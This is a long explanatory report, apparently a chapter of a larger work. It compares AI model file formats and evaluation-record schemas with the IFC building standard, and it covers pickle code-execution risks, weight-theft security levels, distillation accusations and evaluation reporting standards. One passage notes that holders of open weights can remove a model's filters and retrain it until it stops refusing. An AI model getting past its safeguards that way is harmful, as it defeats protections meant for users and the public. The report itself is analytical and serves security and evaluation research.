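AI developers who publish their models already share a common format for the weights, and it spread without a mandate like Singapore's or Finland's. The format works better than IFC in several ways, mainly because it is designed to do much less. But the companies with the most advanced models mostly withhold their weights, for reasons that have little to do with file formats.

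### A model in 166 bytes

The main format is safetensors, which Hugging Face created for sharing models safely. A tensor is an array of numbers, such as a list or a grid. According to Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors*, a file starts with eight bytes that give the length of a header. The header lists each tensor's name, number type, shape and position, and the rest of the file holds the numbers.

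Take a model with a single layer that turns three inputs into two outputs. It has a two-by-three grid of weights, plus two numbers called biases that it adds at the end. Its header could be:

`{"fc.weight":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2,3],"data_offsets":[0,24]},"fc.bias":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2],"data_offsets":[24,32]}}`

F32 means a 32-bit number, which takes four bytes, so the six weights take 24 bytes and the two biases take eight. The offsets give the start and end of each tensor within the data. The header has 126 one-byte characters, so the whole file is 8 + 126 + 32 = 166 bytes. A program that needs only the biases can skip the first 8 + 126 + 24 = 158 bytes and read the last eight.

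Skipping parts of a file is much more useful when the file is hundreds of gigabytes and a developer wants to spread the model over several processors. Hugging Face reports that loading BLOOM, a large language model, onto eight processors took 45 seconds with safetensors, down from ten minutes.

The library that reads and writes safetensors files had only about 400 lines of code when Hugging Face described it. It is free, so developers can all use the same code, whereas each design software vendor writes its own IFC converter. A certifier would therefore have less to test. Safetensors is also a good example of what Hietanen and Lehtinen called the useful minimum, since it handles one exchange better than the alternative did.

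### Files that run code

The alternative was pickle, Python's built-in way of saving objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and Python carries them out when it opens the file. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that an attacker can use one instruction to import a function that runs operating-system commands, and another to call that function with a command the attacker has chosen. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) gives the example of a model file that deletes everything on the user's machine. A safetensors file contains no instructions, so opening one can't run an attacker's commands in this way.

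Pickle is still in use. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, and found pickle files in 9.3% of them. The publishers included OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. *PickleBall* (2025) found that downloads of pickle models were still rising, and that developers who convert a model to safetensors often keep the pickle version for older software.

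Scanning files before use is a poor substitute for changing the format. In one of the tests by Qin and colleagues, the scanner that Hugging Face uses wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models, and people who see that many false alarms are likely to start ignoring the warnings. As with IFC2x3, an old format stays in use after a better one is available, even when switching takes little effort.

### GGUF and ONNX

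A model in the safetensors format usually comes with several small files that describe, for example, how to split text into pieces. GGUF puts the weights and this information in one file. It is the format used by llama.cpp, a program for running language models on ordinary computers.

ggml's *gguf.md*, the specification, explains that the earlier formats stored a model's settings as a list without labels. Adding a setting broke existing files, which is the same weakness that makes buildingSMART so cautious about changing IFC. GGUF gives each setting a name. Developers can add their own settings under a prefix, and a widely used one may become standard. buildingSMART could treat the national additions to IFC in much the same way.

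Many GGUF files store the weights at reduced precision, which is known as quantization. A model with 7 billion weights takes 14 GB at 16 bits per weight, but only about 3.5 GB at 4 bits. Willison (2026), in *ggml.ai joins Hugging Face to ensure the long-term progress of Local AI*, recalls running a model of this size on a laptop in March 2023, soon after llama.cpp came out. When a developer loads a GGUF file for further training, the software described in Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* converts the weights to 32 bits, which makes a 4-bit model about eight times as large without restoring the lost precision.

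A program can't run a safetensors or GGUF model unless it already has code for that model's architecture, meaning the sequence of calculations that uses the weights. ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) files store this sequence too, as a graph of standard operations such as multiplying two arrays. The ONNX specification requires a program to support every operation in the sets a model lists or reject the model, so the user knows when there is a problem. This is stricter than what happens with IFC, where several programs opened a building and silently dropped its windows.

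These formats overlap. The ggml project created another one partly because other formats had poor support for 4-bit weights and partly because of a "lack of control over direction of future development". The duplication does little harm, because copying an array of numbers between formats is much easier than translating a wall in a building model from one format to another.

### What conversion changes

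In *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, Rane (2026) used four common tools to convert four image classifiers and a model that judges the sentiment of sentences, then compared the converted models' answers with the originals' on 7,854 images and 1,938 sentences. All 34 conversions that strictly kept 32-bit precision matched the original's answer every time. No comparable IFC test has come close to that level of agreement.

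Converting to 8 bits was less reliable. One 8-bit version of the image classifier ResNet 50 gave a different answer from the original for 4.07% of the images, although its accuracy fell by only 0.15 percentage points. It corrected 102 of the original's mistakes and made 114 new ones, which nearly cancelled out in the overall score. Results also depended heavily on the tool used. With the same weights for another classifier, EfficientNet, 17% of the answers changed with one tool and 98% with another.

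Rane suggests checking a conversion with the 200 inputs on which the original model came closest to a tie. In his tests, this check flagged every conversion that changed at least 0.5% of answers and none of the exact ones. A developer could publish such inputs and the original answers with the weights, much as Noardo and colleagues suggested recording each wall's volume in the file. However, Rane tested small models, and a language model that writes long answers would need a different comparison.

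### From Hugging Face to the Linux Foundation

On 8 April 2026, safetensors joined the PyTorch Foundation. PyTorch is a widely used library for building AI models, and its foundation is part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects. According to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026), the Linux Foundation now holds the trademark, the code repository and the project's governance. Hugging Face's two core maintainers remain on the Technical Steering Committee and still lead the project day to day, but other people can become maintainers through a documented process. As with IFC, a company with a commercial interest helped start the format and later gave up control. Hugging Face waited until safetensors was in wide use, whereas the IFC alliance opened its schema when few programs could use it well.

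The maintainers of safetensors are working with the PyTorch team so that PyTorch itself can save models in the format. They also plan to let weights load directly onto processors from different makers, let each processor load only its share of a model, and formally support more low-precision number types.

The Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* (2026) quotes one of the foundation's executives calling safetensors "a de facto standard for open-weight model distribution". He has an interest in saying so, but safetensors is the default format on Hugging Face. Hugging Face's transfer of the project to the PyTorch Foundation mainly protects users in case the company later changes its mind about the format. It probably changes little in the short term, since the same people make most of the decisions. Hugging Face has also become more important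 to GGUF, the file format used by llama.cpp. Willison reports that ggml.ai, the team behind llama.cpp, joined the company in February 2026.

### What a weights file leaves out

Anyone can read the eight numbers in the 166-byte file, but the file doesn't specify what to do with them. Standard libraries already have the code for most models, which use common architectures, but models with new architectures need their own code. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) found custom code in 36,697 of about 2.1 million Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74%. Users have to let this code run on their machines, so a malicious developer who can't hide an attack in a safetensors file can put it in the Python file next to it.

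A language model also needs a tokenizer, which splits text into the numbered pieces the model works with. With the wrong tokenizer, the model receives the wrong numbers and produces nonsense. The chat template arranges the conversation, marking where the user's message ends and the model's reply should begin. It is a short program. The one for Google's Gemma 4 has about 250 lines, according to *What's in a GGUF, besides the weights* by NobodyWho, which develops software for running models locally.

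| Part of a working model | Is there a common description? |
| --- | --- |
| Weights and their number type | Yes, in safetensors, GGUF and ONNX |
| Architecture | Yes in ONNX; elsewhere a name or a configuration file, sometimes with custom code |
| Tokenizer | Largely, through GGUF fields and Hugging Face's tokenizer files |
| Chat template | Yes, in a shared template language |
| Low-precision number types | Partly; GGUF has its own, and safetensors is adding more |
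| Settings for choosing the next word | Partly; GGUF added fields for them recently |
| How the model calls outside tools | No, each family of models has its own form |
| Serving software and its settings | No general convention for reporting them |
| Safeguards and hidden instructions in a deployed product | No |

NobodyWho complains that developers of serving software rush to write new code for tool calls whenever a model comes out. Even Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, which come from the same developer, format tool calls differently. A GGUF file also has no reliable way to indicate whether its model can use tools or understand images.

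The serving software affects results as well as convenience. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a study in which accuracy on one test varied by 16.6 percentage points across five programs running the same weights. None of the formats covers what a company builds around its model, such as filters that block dangerous requests, so even a perfect copy of the weights would not reproduce the product that customers use.

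### Why developers keep the weights

An architect who sends an engineer a building model gives away fairly little, because the client is already paying for the design and it suits only one site. An AI developer's weights are what it sells, and once they are published, any company with enough computers can rent out the same model. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) looked at 29 companies that hosted models in late 2025. Twenty-three of them offered DeepSeek-V3/R1, whose Chinese developer publishes its weights. If a developer that relies on access fees did the same, it would be competing with hosts that paid nothing for the training.

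Theft is a further concern, because a thief who copies the weights gets the result of the whole training run in one file. A 2024 report on protecting weights by the research institute RAND, summarised in Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, identified 38 distinct methods of attack. It also defined five levels of security, from SL1, which keeps out amateurs, to SL5, which is meant to withstand a high-priority operation by the world's most capable states. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have since written a standard for the top level, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*.

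*Security Architecture*, a part of that standard, requires computers with direct access to the weights to sit in separate enclaves inside an already isolated network. Every facility has to meet all the requirements, so a developer could send the weights to a partner only if the partner built a similar data centre. Developers seem to be a long way from meeting these requirements. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, guessed that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3.

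Each extra copy also gives thieves another target. Suppose, for illustration, that a company has a 2% chance of having the file stolen in a given year. If ten equally secure companies hold it and their risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. If some companies were less secure than others, the developer would have to rely on the weakest.

Misuse is harder to control once a developer releases the weights. A developer that hosts its own model can refuse requests, suspend accounts and fix a weakness for all its customers at once. Someone with the weights can run the model without the developer's filters and train it further until it stops refusing. If researchers discover a dangerous ability a month after release, the developer can't recall the copies. By contrast, an architect who finds a mistake in a wall can send everyone a corrected file, and nobody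 has a reason to keep using the old one.

### The dispute over distillation

In 2026 US developers and officials accused Chinese companies of copying American models through distillation, which trains one model on another's answers and doesn't require access to the weights. CyberInsider notes that the technique is legitimate in itself. The dispute is about companies using it on a competitor's model without permission.

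OpenAI made the accusation against DeepSeek and others in a February memo to a congressional committee, which Mahmood quoted in testimony in April. Later that month Michael Kratsios, the president's chief science and technology adviser, accused entities "principally based in China" of deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns (WYSU, 2026). In September the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies listed which American models each company had targeted and how it disguised its requests.

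According to CyberScoop, the agencies wrote that these campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. Millions of disguised requests would show that a company copied answers on a large scale, but not how much of its model's ability came from those answers. TechRadar reports that the Chinese embassy had denied earlier accusations and said that Beijing attaches great importance to protecting intellectual property.

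If the accusations are right, withholding the weights protects a developer less than it might seem, because a competitor can learn a lot from the model's answers alone. The dispute also makes voluntary sharing less likely, since a company trying to stop competitors from collecting its model's answers will not want to give them the model itself.

It could also make developers nervous about publishing detailed test results, since these contain answers. But test results contain much less text than the campaigns collected. CyberInsider reports that the campaigns used billions of tokens, which are words or parts of words. A test with 10,000 questions and answers of 1,000 tokens each would produce 10 million tokens, or 1% of one billion.

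### The case for open weights

Publishing the weights has large benefits, including some that IFC was supposed to bring. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patients' records to a supplier. A company can adapt the model to its work, or keep using a version it has already tested after the developer replaces it. Li and colleagues found that people kept using older open models after newer ones came out.

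Customers can also compare hosts' prices. Li and colleagues found that choosing among hosts for about 1.5 million requests to the model Qwen3-32B cost 37.8% less than paying the official price. Several of the researchers work for the company whose service collected the data, and they didn't check that every host's answers were equally good. Still, a customer of a closed model may have no other host to compare.

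Outside researchers also benefit. Rane, an independent researcher, could test 116 combinations of model and software without asking any developer's permission. White-box tests of a closed model require the developer's consent, even if the results might embarrass the developer.

These arguments for releasing weights are strongest for models whose abilities are already widely available, because withholding one more such model prevents little misuse. They are weaker for a model that can do something dangerous that no public model can, because nobody can reverse its release. People disagree about where current models fall, and about how much to worry if a few companies control the best ones. A developer can also release some models and withhold others. Siddiq and colleagues mention that OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its first open-weight language models since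 GPT-2. It kept its other models closed even though the safetensors format was available for sharing them, so the lack of a shared file format doesn't explain that decision.

### Testing a model without a copy

Evaluators can often test a model without owning it. The simplest way is through a programming interface (API), which lets their software send the model questions and receive answers. This is enough to measure how well a model writes code or how often it refuses dangerous requests. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a French government service that lets people compare models' answers and that reaches closed models through an API.

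The people who run the service point out that they can't verify whether an answer comes from the language model alone. The supplier may also process the question first, send it to a different model or use outside tools. This may be fine when testing the product, since customers' questions are handled the same way, but it is a serious gap when testing the model. A developer could narrow the gap by giving evaluators a fixed version of the model and a log of any other software involved.

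An evaluator can also work at the developer's offices, and may be able to see internal logs and interview staff there. The three researchers who investigated the breach of Hugging Face worked this way, but they couldn't query the main model involved, so they had less access to it than an API customer has to a public model. Working on site is of little use without an agreement about what the evaluator can do there.

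For tests that need the model's internals, the evaluator's code could run next to the weights inside the developer's secure network, and only the results would leave. This would especially help catch manipulated answers, as in the audits that Goyal and colleagues simulated. *Security Architecture* already separates the computers that hold the weights from the wider network where research staff work, and an evaluator could work there too. The developer could also limit how much data leaves. With a limit of 1 MB a day, smuggling out a 500 GB file would take almost 1,400 years.

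This arrangement still requires trust on both sides, because the developer has to let unfamiliar code run alongside the weights, its most valuable asset, and the evaluator has to believe that the model in the enclave is the one customers use. A common format could help a little, because an evaluator could write a test once and run it at several companies. It would mostly need to standardise how evaluators request a model's internal values, and the weights could stay in whatever format the developer likes.

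### Leaving a hosted model

Suppose an insurer has built a claims assistant on a closed model that it rents. The supplier raises its prices by 30%, and the insurer wants to leave. Because it doesn't have the weights, it has to move its application to a different model.

Some of that work comes from differences in format, because a new supplier may expect requests in a different form from the one the insurer's software sends. Li and colleagues tested 18 hosts of open models and found that, on average, 12.2 of them supported each model through an interface compatible with OpenAI's, and only 3.6 through one compatible with Anthropic's. A common interface has therefore emerged without a standards body, but OpenAI designed it for its own products. Compatibility can also be incomplete. Some hosts returned a success code when a request had failed, so the insurer's software might treat an error as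 an answer.

The insurer would also have to rewrite its instructions, which its staff had adjusted over months to suit the old model. It would then have to test thousands of old claims to see where the new model behaves differently. If the old supplier had trained a special version on the insurer's data, that version would stay with the supplier. These costs resemble the retraining costs in the office networks Forman and Chen studied.

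To switch models easily, such a customer would need a common interface, including a single format for tool calls and errors. It would also need to export its instructions, training examples and past conversations so that it could adapt and test another model with them. Before the supplier withdrew an old version, the customer would need enough notice to run it alongside its replacement. A large customer could put most of this in a contract without asking for the weights.

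With an open model, the insurer could take the same weights to a new host. But Li and colleagues warn that the same name doesn't prove that two hosts are running the same model, since a host may have reduced the precision of the weights or added its own instructions. Before switching, the insurer should send the new host the claims for which the old host's answers were least certain and compare the results.

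## Evaluation records: what common schemas have made comparable

AI developers have less reason to withhold test results than model weights, because the results are worth less to a competitor or a thief. Many results are already public, but people record them in incompatible formats and leave out details that affect the scores. The closest AI counterpart to IFC is Every Eval Ever, which combines a common schema with a public collection of records. The EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers from many institutions, launched it in February 2026, and taking part is voluntary.

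### What one record holds

A record in Every Eval Ever is a JSON file about one run of an evaluation on one model. Batzner and colleagues divide it into blocks:

- The source block states whether the contributor ran the test or copied the result from a paper or leaderboard. It also states whether the evaluator was the model's developer or an independent party.
- The model block names the model and how the evaluator reached it, for example through a company's API or with software on a local machine.
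- The settings block covers choices such as the maximum length of an answer and the temperature, which controls how much randomness there is in the model's choice of words.
- The results block holds the scores and what they mean. A score of 0.31 could be good on a test of toxic language, where lower is better, but poor on a programming test.

An optional companion file holds the instance-level data, with one line for each test item. For agents, which are models that use tools over many steps, it can also hold every tool call. A simplified record without the optional parts might look like this:

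`{"model_info":{"id":"meta/llama-65b"},"eval_library":{"name":"HELM"},"evaluation_results":[{"evaluation_name":"MMLU","metric_config":{"lower_is_better":false},"score_details":{"score":0.637}}]}`

Each value has a label, as in a GGUF file, so adding a field doesn't break older records.

About 40 researchers gave structured feedback on the schema, and about 110 more commented informally. A field qualified if somebody already reported it, most contributors thought people needed it to interpret or reuse a score, and others could be expected to report it in future. Behrman wished IFC had taken a similar approach, starting with information people were already using.

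### Converters, checks and corrections

The collection draws on 31 reporting formats. Translating directly between every pair would take 930 translators. Every Eval Ever needs only 31, because nobody has to convert the results back to their original formats.

Batzner and colleagues wrote converters for three widely used evaluation harnesses: Stanford's HELM, EleutherAI's lm-eval-harness and the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect AI. HELM splits a run across several files, so its converter combines the prompts and answers from one file with the scores from another. Lm-eval-harness records whether a higher score is better, while the common schema records whether a lower one is, so its converter reverses the value. Inspect AI may record the same model under different names depending on which company hosts it, so its converter tries to find a standard name.

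A converter can also introduce errors. If lm-eval-harness has no numeric score for an item, the converter records a zero and marks the answer as wrong. Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly and 50 have no score because the software failed. Recalculating the result from the converted file gives 80%, although the model got 84% of the scored questions right. The project handles settings such as temperature better, by leaving out unknown values.

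Automatic validation checks that every submission has the required fields, that values have the right type and that any companion file exists. It also warns of likely duplicates. A maintainer then reviews the submission. As with buildingSMART's validation service, a file can pass these checks and still contain a false result.

Accepted records never change. To correct one, a contributor adds a new record and links the two. If a record is simply wrong, the maintainers mark it as retracted but keep it, so that other researchers can reproduce analyses that used it. The maintainers can also mark a result as disputed, but they don't decide which of two valid runs is correct. Nobody had yet disputed a record when Batzner and colleagues described these procedures.

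Changes to the schema start with a public proposal. After a discussion, the maintainers try to reach consensus. If they can't, they decide by majority and publish the objections. Older records stay valid under the schema version that applied when they were submitted.

### One name for different measurements

The two MMLU scores for LLaMA 65B show what a common format has to capture. Batzner and colleagues attribute the 63.7 to HELM and the 48.8 to lm-eval-harness. The developers of LLaMA had used a third program, adapted from the code of the Berkeley team that created the test, according to Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*

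All three programs used the same questions, but a harness also needs a rule for what counts as the model's answer. The harness can compare the text the model writes with the correct answer, or check which of the listed options the model gives the highest probability. These methods can score the same question differently, because a model might write the correct letter but give a higher probability to the wording of another option.

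Every Eval Ever keeps both LLaMA scores, each with the name of its harness. If someone submits a third score without naming the harness, the software issues a warning but accepts the score. A researcher can leave that score out of any comparison that depends on the harness.

Perplexity is a similar case. It measures how well a model predicts a text, and lower is better. An evaluator adds up the model's loss over the whole text, where the loss is larger if the model gave a low probability to what came next. Perplexity is then

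*e*^(*L*/*N*)

where *L* is the total loss and *N* is the length of the text. Some programs count the length in tokens and others count it in words.

| Model | Perplexity per token | Perplexity per word |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.86 | 12.29 |
| Llama-2-7B | 5.47 | 8.79 |

Both figures for Llama-2-7B come from the same total loss. They differ because the text has about 1.28 tokens per word. A researcher who compresses the model, measures a perplexity of 8.79 per word and compares it with a published 5.47 per token might conclude that compression had made the model 60% worse, even if it had no effect. The choice of unit also affects comparisons between models. OPT's perplexity is twice Llama's per token but only 1.4 times as high per word.

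A common schema for evaluation records has to give different measurements different names, because people have used one word for several of them. IFC has the opposite problem, with forty ways to record one fact about a wall.

Naming is still unsettled in Every Eval Ever. In July 2026 the EvalEval Coalition collected comments on version 0.2.2 of the schema, and its *Review summary* lists more open comments on the field that identifies the metric than on any other. Contributors also complained that an average over many tests looks the same as the score on one test. Global MMLU Lite, for example, has a score for each language and one for all languages together, and nothing in the schema distinguishes them.

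### Rerunning 42 HELM evaluations

Batzner and colleagues also checked whether shared records help explain why a result changes when someone repeats a test. They reran 14 HELM benchmarks on three models, Pythia-6.9B, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B, and converted both the official HELM results and their own to the common schema.

Items were matched by a hash of the prompt and the first correct answer. A hash is a short code that software computes from a text and that changes if the text does. The matching worked for 39 of the 42 combinations of model and benchmark. The other three came from Entity-Matching, a benchmark about whether two product descriptions refer to the same thing.

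Both sets of Entity-Matching results had 1,000 items with the same ID numbers, but none of the questions matched. HELM draws a random sample from a table of products. A newer version of a common data library had put the rows in a different order, so the same instructions selected different products. Anyone who matched the results by number would have compared answers to unrelated questions. The hashes revealed the problem, but the researchers had to run HELM with older software versions to find the cause.

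In a test of simple reasoning, Pythia's answers in the official run were blank and scored zero, while some of its answers in the new run were correct. Older HELM logs showed that the model had produced text in the official run. Each answer began with a line break, which HELM treated as a signal to stop, so it deleted everything that followed. The official run had used a copy of the model served by a hosting company, while the new run used a local copy. The converted records showed the blank answers but not what caused them.

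The scores for WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, matched about 92% of the time for all three models. The test's temperature setting makes answers vary randomly, so some disagreement is normal. If a model has probability *p* of getting an item right each time, two independent runs will agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². With *p* at 4.2%, they agree about 92% of the time even if both runs were carried out correctly. The record included the temperature, which was enough to suggest this explanation.

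The researchers couldn't explain the smaller differences that remained, mostly for Pythia, but the serving software or numerical precision may have caused them. A shared record can therefore show that two results aren't comparable, and sometimes why, but an investigator may also need the original logs and software. Certifiers of evaluation software should keep those logs and software too, because a round-trip test of a record would miss anything the harness had already deleted.

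### The settings people leave out

By May 2026 the collection covered 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. Batzner and colleagues measured how often each field was filled in for each of the 31 formats, then averaged these rates, giving each format equal weight.

| Field | Average share filled in |
| --- | --- |
| Model name | 100% |
| Link to the benchmark's data or source | 96% |
| Identifier of the metric | 77% |
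| Number of samples | 30% |
| Inference platform (where the model ran) | 27% |
| Temperature | 23% |
| Maximum answer length | 23% |
| Number of parameters in the model | 3% |

These averages make the collection look more complete than it is, because they give a small, well-documented format the same weight as a huge one with little detail. Across individual results, the inference platform is missing or unknown more than 98% of the time. About 71% of the results come from alphaXiv, a website for research papers, and papers often report scores without the settings used to produce them.

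Even when a field is filled in, its values may be inconsistent. The list of the most frequently tested models has separate entries for "Claude-3.5-Sonnet", with 610 results, and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet", with 604. Together they would rank second, just ahead of GPT-4. Software that treats them as different models will miss comparisons between the two sets of results, and the total of 22,235 models is probably too high for the same reason.

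*Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that addresses some of these problems. It merges different names for the same model, adds benchmark descriptions and shows readers what is missing. A researcher sees which settings are absent, while a policymaker sees a plain sentence such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented."

The tool also replaces a bare benchmark name with a more precise path. For example, it can trace a claim that GPT-5 scored 99.4% on MATH, a collection of mathematics problems, to the advanced problems in one version of the test, as reported by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. This helps with the complaint about averages, since a reader can tell a score on part of a test from a score on the whole.

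Ghosh and colleagues applied the tool to 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,843 results. They found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one setting needed for a basic rerun. The typical benchmark had 10.7% of the documentation they looked for.

Independent checks were also rare, since 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. Results differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 94 of 181 groups where several organisations had measured the same thing. GPT-5's scores on one mathematics test ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%.

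Some of these differences may be due to chance. On a test with 100 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so two careful evaluators could easily differ by more than the threshold. The tool may also match results that aren't comparable. It found scores of 20.9% and 61.8% for "Llama 3.2" on the same benchmark, but Llama 3.2 is a family of models of different sizes, and the two organisations may have tested different ones.

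Developers' own reports seemed to be the least complete. For 180 pairs that both a developer and an outside party had reported, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings, compared with 16.6% for the outsiders' records. But developers may have published settings that the records lack, because volunteers copy many results from other websites and may lose details when they do. In July 2026 contributors were also still arguing about how to define the field that separates developers from outsiders, and had proposed a correction for results copied from the website LLM Stats.

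### Accepting incomplete records

If Batzner and colleagues had rejected every record that lacked a temperature or a maximum answer length, they would have had very little left. Keeping only the results with all the basic settings in the study by Ghosh and colleagues would leave 1,763 of the 50,461 combinations, or 3.5%, and probably few results from developers themselves.

Throwing results away is also expensive. Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating the tests in their collection with a mid-priced model would cost about $221,000, assuming 1,000 questions per test and a second model to mark the answers. Their estimates range from about $4,000 to $368,000, depending mostly on the model's price. An old score recorded without its settings may still show that a benchmark has become too easy for most models.

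However, a collection that accepts records with missing settings can make results look more comparable than they are. If 63.7 and 48.8 appear in the same column, someone will rank them. Contributors also have little reason to look for the missing settings.

A strict standard doesn't guarantee honest answers either. If a form requires a temperature, a contributor who doesn't know it may enter zero. In the July review, participants were still discussing when to allow "unknown" as an answer.

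One collection could combine the two approaches by accepting incomplete records but requiring certain fields for each use. To appear in a ranking, for example, a result might need to list its harness, version, prompt format and number of samples. The collection would still keep older results that lack these fields for people who want to study them. IFC's model view definitions similarly set requirements for particular uses.

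### A standard for chemical and biological tests

A developer's claim that a model can't help someone make a biological weapon needs more explanation than a leaderboard ranking does. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting the tests behind such claims, developed with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The standard has 28 criteria, some of which are alternatives.

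Under STREAM, a developer should explain which threat a test addresses and what score would suggest a dangerous ability. It should give an example question, describe how it got the best performance out of the model, and say which safeguards were active. It should also compare the model with human experts and report any notable disagreement about the results. Official guidance, such as *What information should AI evaluators share?* from Canada's ISED, recommends sharing some of the same information.

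Under STREAM, a report can earn partial credit for the minimum information on each point and full credit for more. STREAM therefore doesn't reject incomplete reports outright, but it sets a much higher standard than Every Eval Ever. It assesses only the report, so a developer could do well by clearly describing a poor test.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the criteria to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria they considered, 16 were fully or partly met by at least one report, and the other seven were met by none. For example, no report included a sample question from its benchmarks or a concrete description of the evidence that would disprove its conclusions.

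All three researchers had helped write STREAM, so they were applying their own standard. They invited the companies to challenge the assessments. The reports came out before STREAM, so they show what developers chose to publish in spring 2025 but can't show whether the standard has since changed anything.

The most useful example is a virology test in which models troubleshoot laboratory procedures. OpenAI reported that o3 and an older model, o1, both scored 59%, which suggests that the newer model was no better. But OpenAI had used an easier version in which the model picks one correct answer. When the test's creators required models to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The creators published this method after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI couldn't have followed it.

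A leaderboard could list all four scores correctly under the test's name and still mislead a reader about o3. The form of the question may matter as much as the score for a safety decision, because an easy version can hide an increase in ability once models reach the top score.

### Questions one at a time

OpenEval uses the individual test question as its basic unit. Its schema links each question to the responses of many models, along with the exact prompt, settings and scores. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) describes a collection of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 questions.

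Models' scores on individual questions can reveal faulty questions. On a good test, models that do well overall should usually do better on each question. Researchers can check this by correlating models' scores on one question with their scores on all the others. For one MMLU question the correlation was 0.84, but for some others it was near zero or negative, meaning that stronger models did no better or even did worse. Such a question may have a wrong answer key or ambiguous wording.

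Researchers can see other problems only by looking at many questions together. One benchmark is supposed to test simple deduction by asking, for example, which animal Emily the wolf is afraid of. When the researchers grouped questions that the same models tended to get right or wrong, the groups largely matched the correct answers. All 240 questions with the answer "sheep" fell into one group, and 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" fell into another. The models may partly have been guessing which animals are frightening, and a total score would not show this.

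These analyses could also help with safety tests, and OpenEval includes several, such as SafetyBench and Do-Not-Answer. But a high score on a public safety benchmark isn't the same as an argument that a model is safe to release, and the schemes differ in how much they help make one.

| Scheme | What it describes | Most useful for | What it lacks as safety evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every Eval Ever | One run of a model on a test | Leaderboards and research across many tests | Main fields for the threat and for what a score implies |
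| Evaluation Cards | Published results for models and benchmarks | Finding gaps and conflicting scores | Any judgement of whether a score is acceptable |
| STREAM | A chemical or biological test in a developer's report | Assessing a safety claim | Data that software can easily compare |
| OpenEval | One question and the models' responses | Checking the quality of tests | A way to publish dangerous questions |

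STREAM is the most useful of these for a regulator assessing a single report. A report could follow both STREAM and Every Eval Ever, explaining the threat and linking to structured records of the scores. Readers could then check its conclusions without retyping numbers from a PDF.

### Questions that must stay secret

Once test questions are public, developers may include them in training data, deliberately or by accident, and a model may then score well because it was trained on the answers. Questions about weapons may also contain information that nobody should publish.

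*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* answers the first concern by pointing out that developers can filter known questions out of their training data. It would also allow keeping some questions private, limiting access to verified researchers or delaying publication. A delay works well if the test will soon be out of date, but it doesn't help with a biology question that could remain dangerous for years.

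Under STREAM, a developer can leave sensitive details out of its report if it shows them to an independent third party, such as an AI security institute, and publishes a statement from that party. The evidence then depends on how carefully that party checked the details. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 described a private test with 33 questions about biological weapons but gave no example. Even a redacted one would have helped readers tell whether the test covered simple facts or planning.

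Hashes could solve a smaller part of the problem. Two evaluators who hold the same secret test could compare hashes of their questions to confirm that they used the same version. This would have exposed the mismatch in Entity-Matching without revealing any questions. But anyone who guesses a question and its answer can check the guess by computing the hash, so evaluators should probably share the hashes only with each other.

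### Agents and human judges

An agent's result depends heavily on its scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and manages its work. Batzner and colleagues compare two scaffolds on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. Switching from CORE-Agent to Claude Code raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 42.2% to 77.8% but lowered the older Opus 4.1's from 51.1% to 42.2%. A record that left out the scaffold would therefore be of little use for choosing between the two models.

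Agents with the same score can differ in cost. On another benchmark, two scaffolds using GPT-5.4 both scored 45.1%, but the whole test cost about $111 with one and $166 with the other. Every Eval Ever can store this information along with the tools and the agent's actions. However, Ghosh and colleagues found that every agent result they examined omitted the plan the agent followed and the limits on its run. Those limits matter because a test with a ten-minute limit is quite different from one with a ten-hour limit.

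The schema also assumes that each result belongs to one model. In the July review, contributors asked how to record a system that passes work between several models. They were told that support would come later, when the maintainers make the schema more modular.

Human judgements are harder to fit into a common schema than a list of right and wrong answers. Some leaderboards ask people which of two responses they prefer and turn the votes into a rating. A rating of 1,200 is hard to interpret without knowing which other models were compared and who voted, and it can change when a new model joins even if the rated model stays the same. Batzner and colleagues say their schema only partly supports such results. STREAM has more detailed reporting criteria for answers marked by people, including who the markers were and how often they agreed.

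### Who sends in the results

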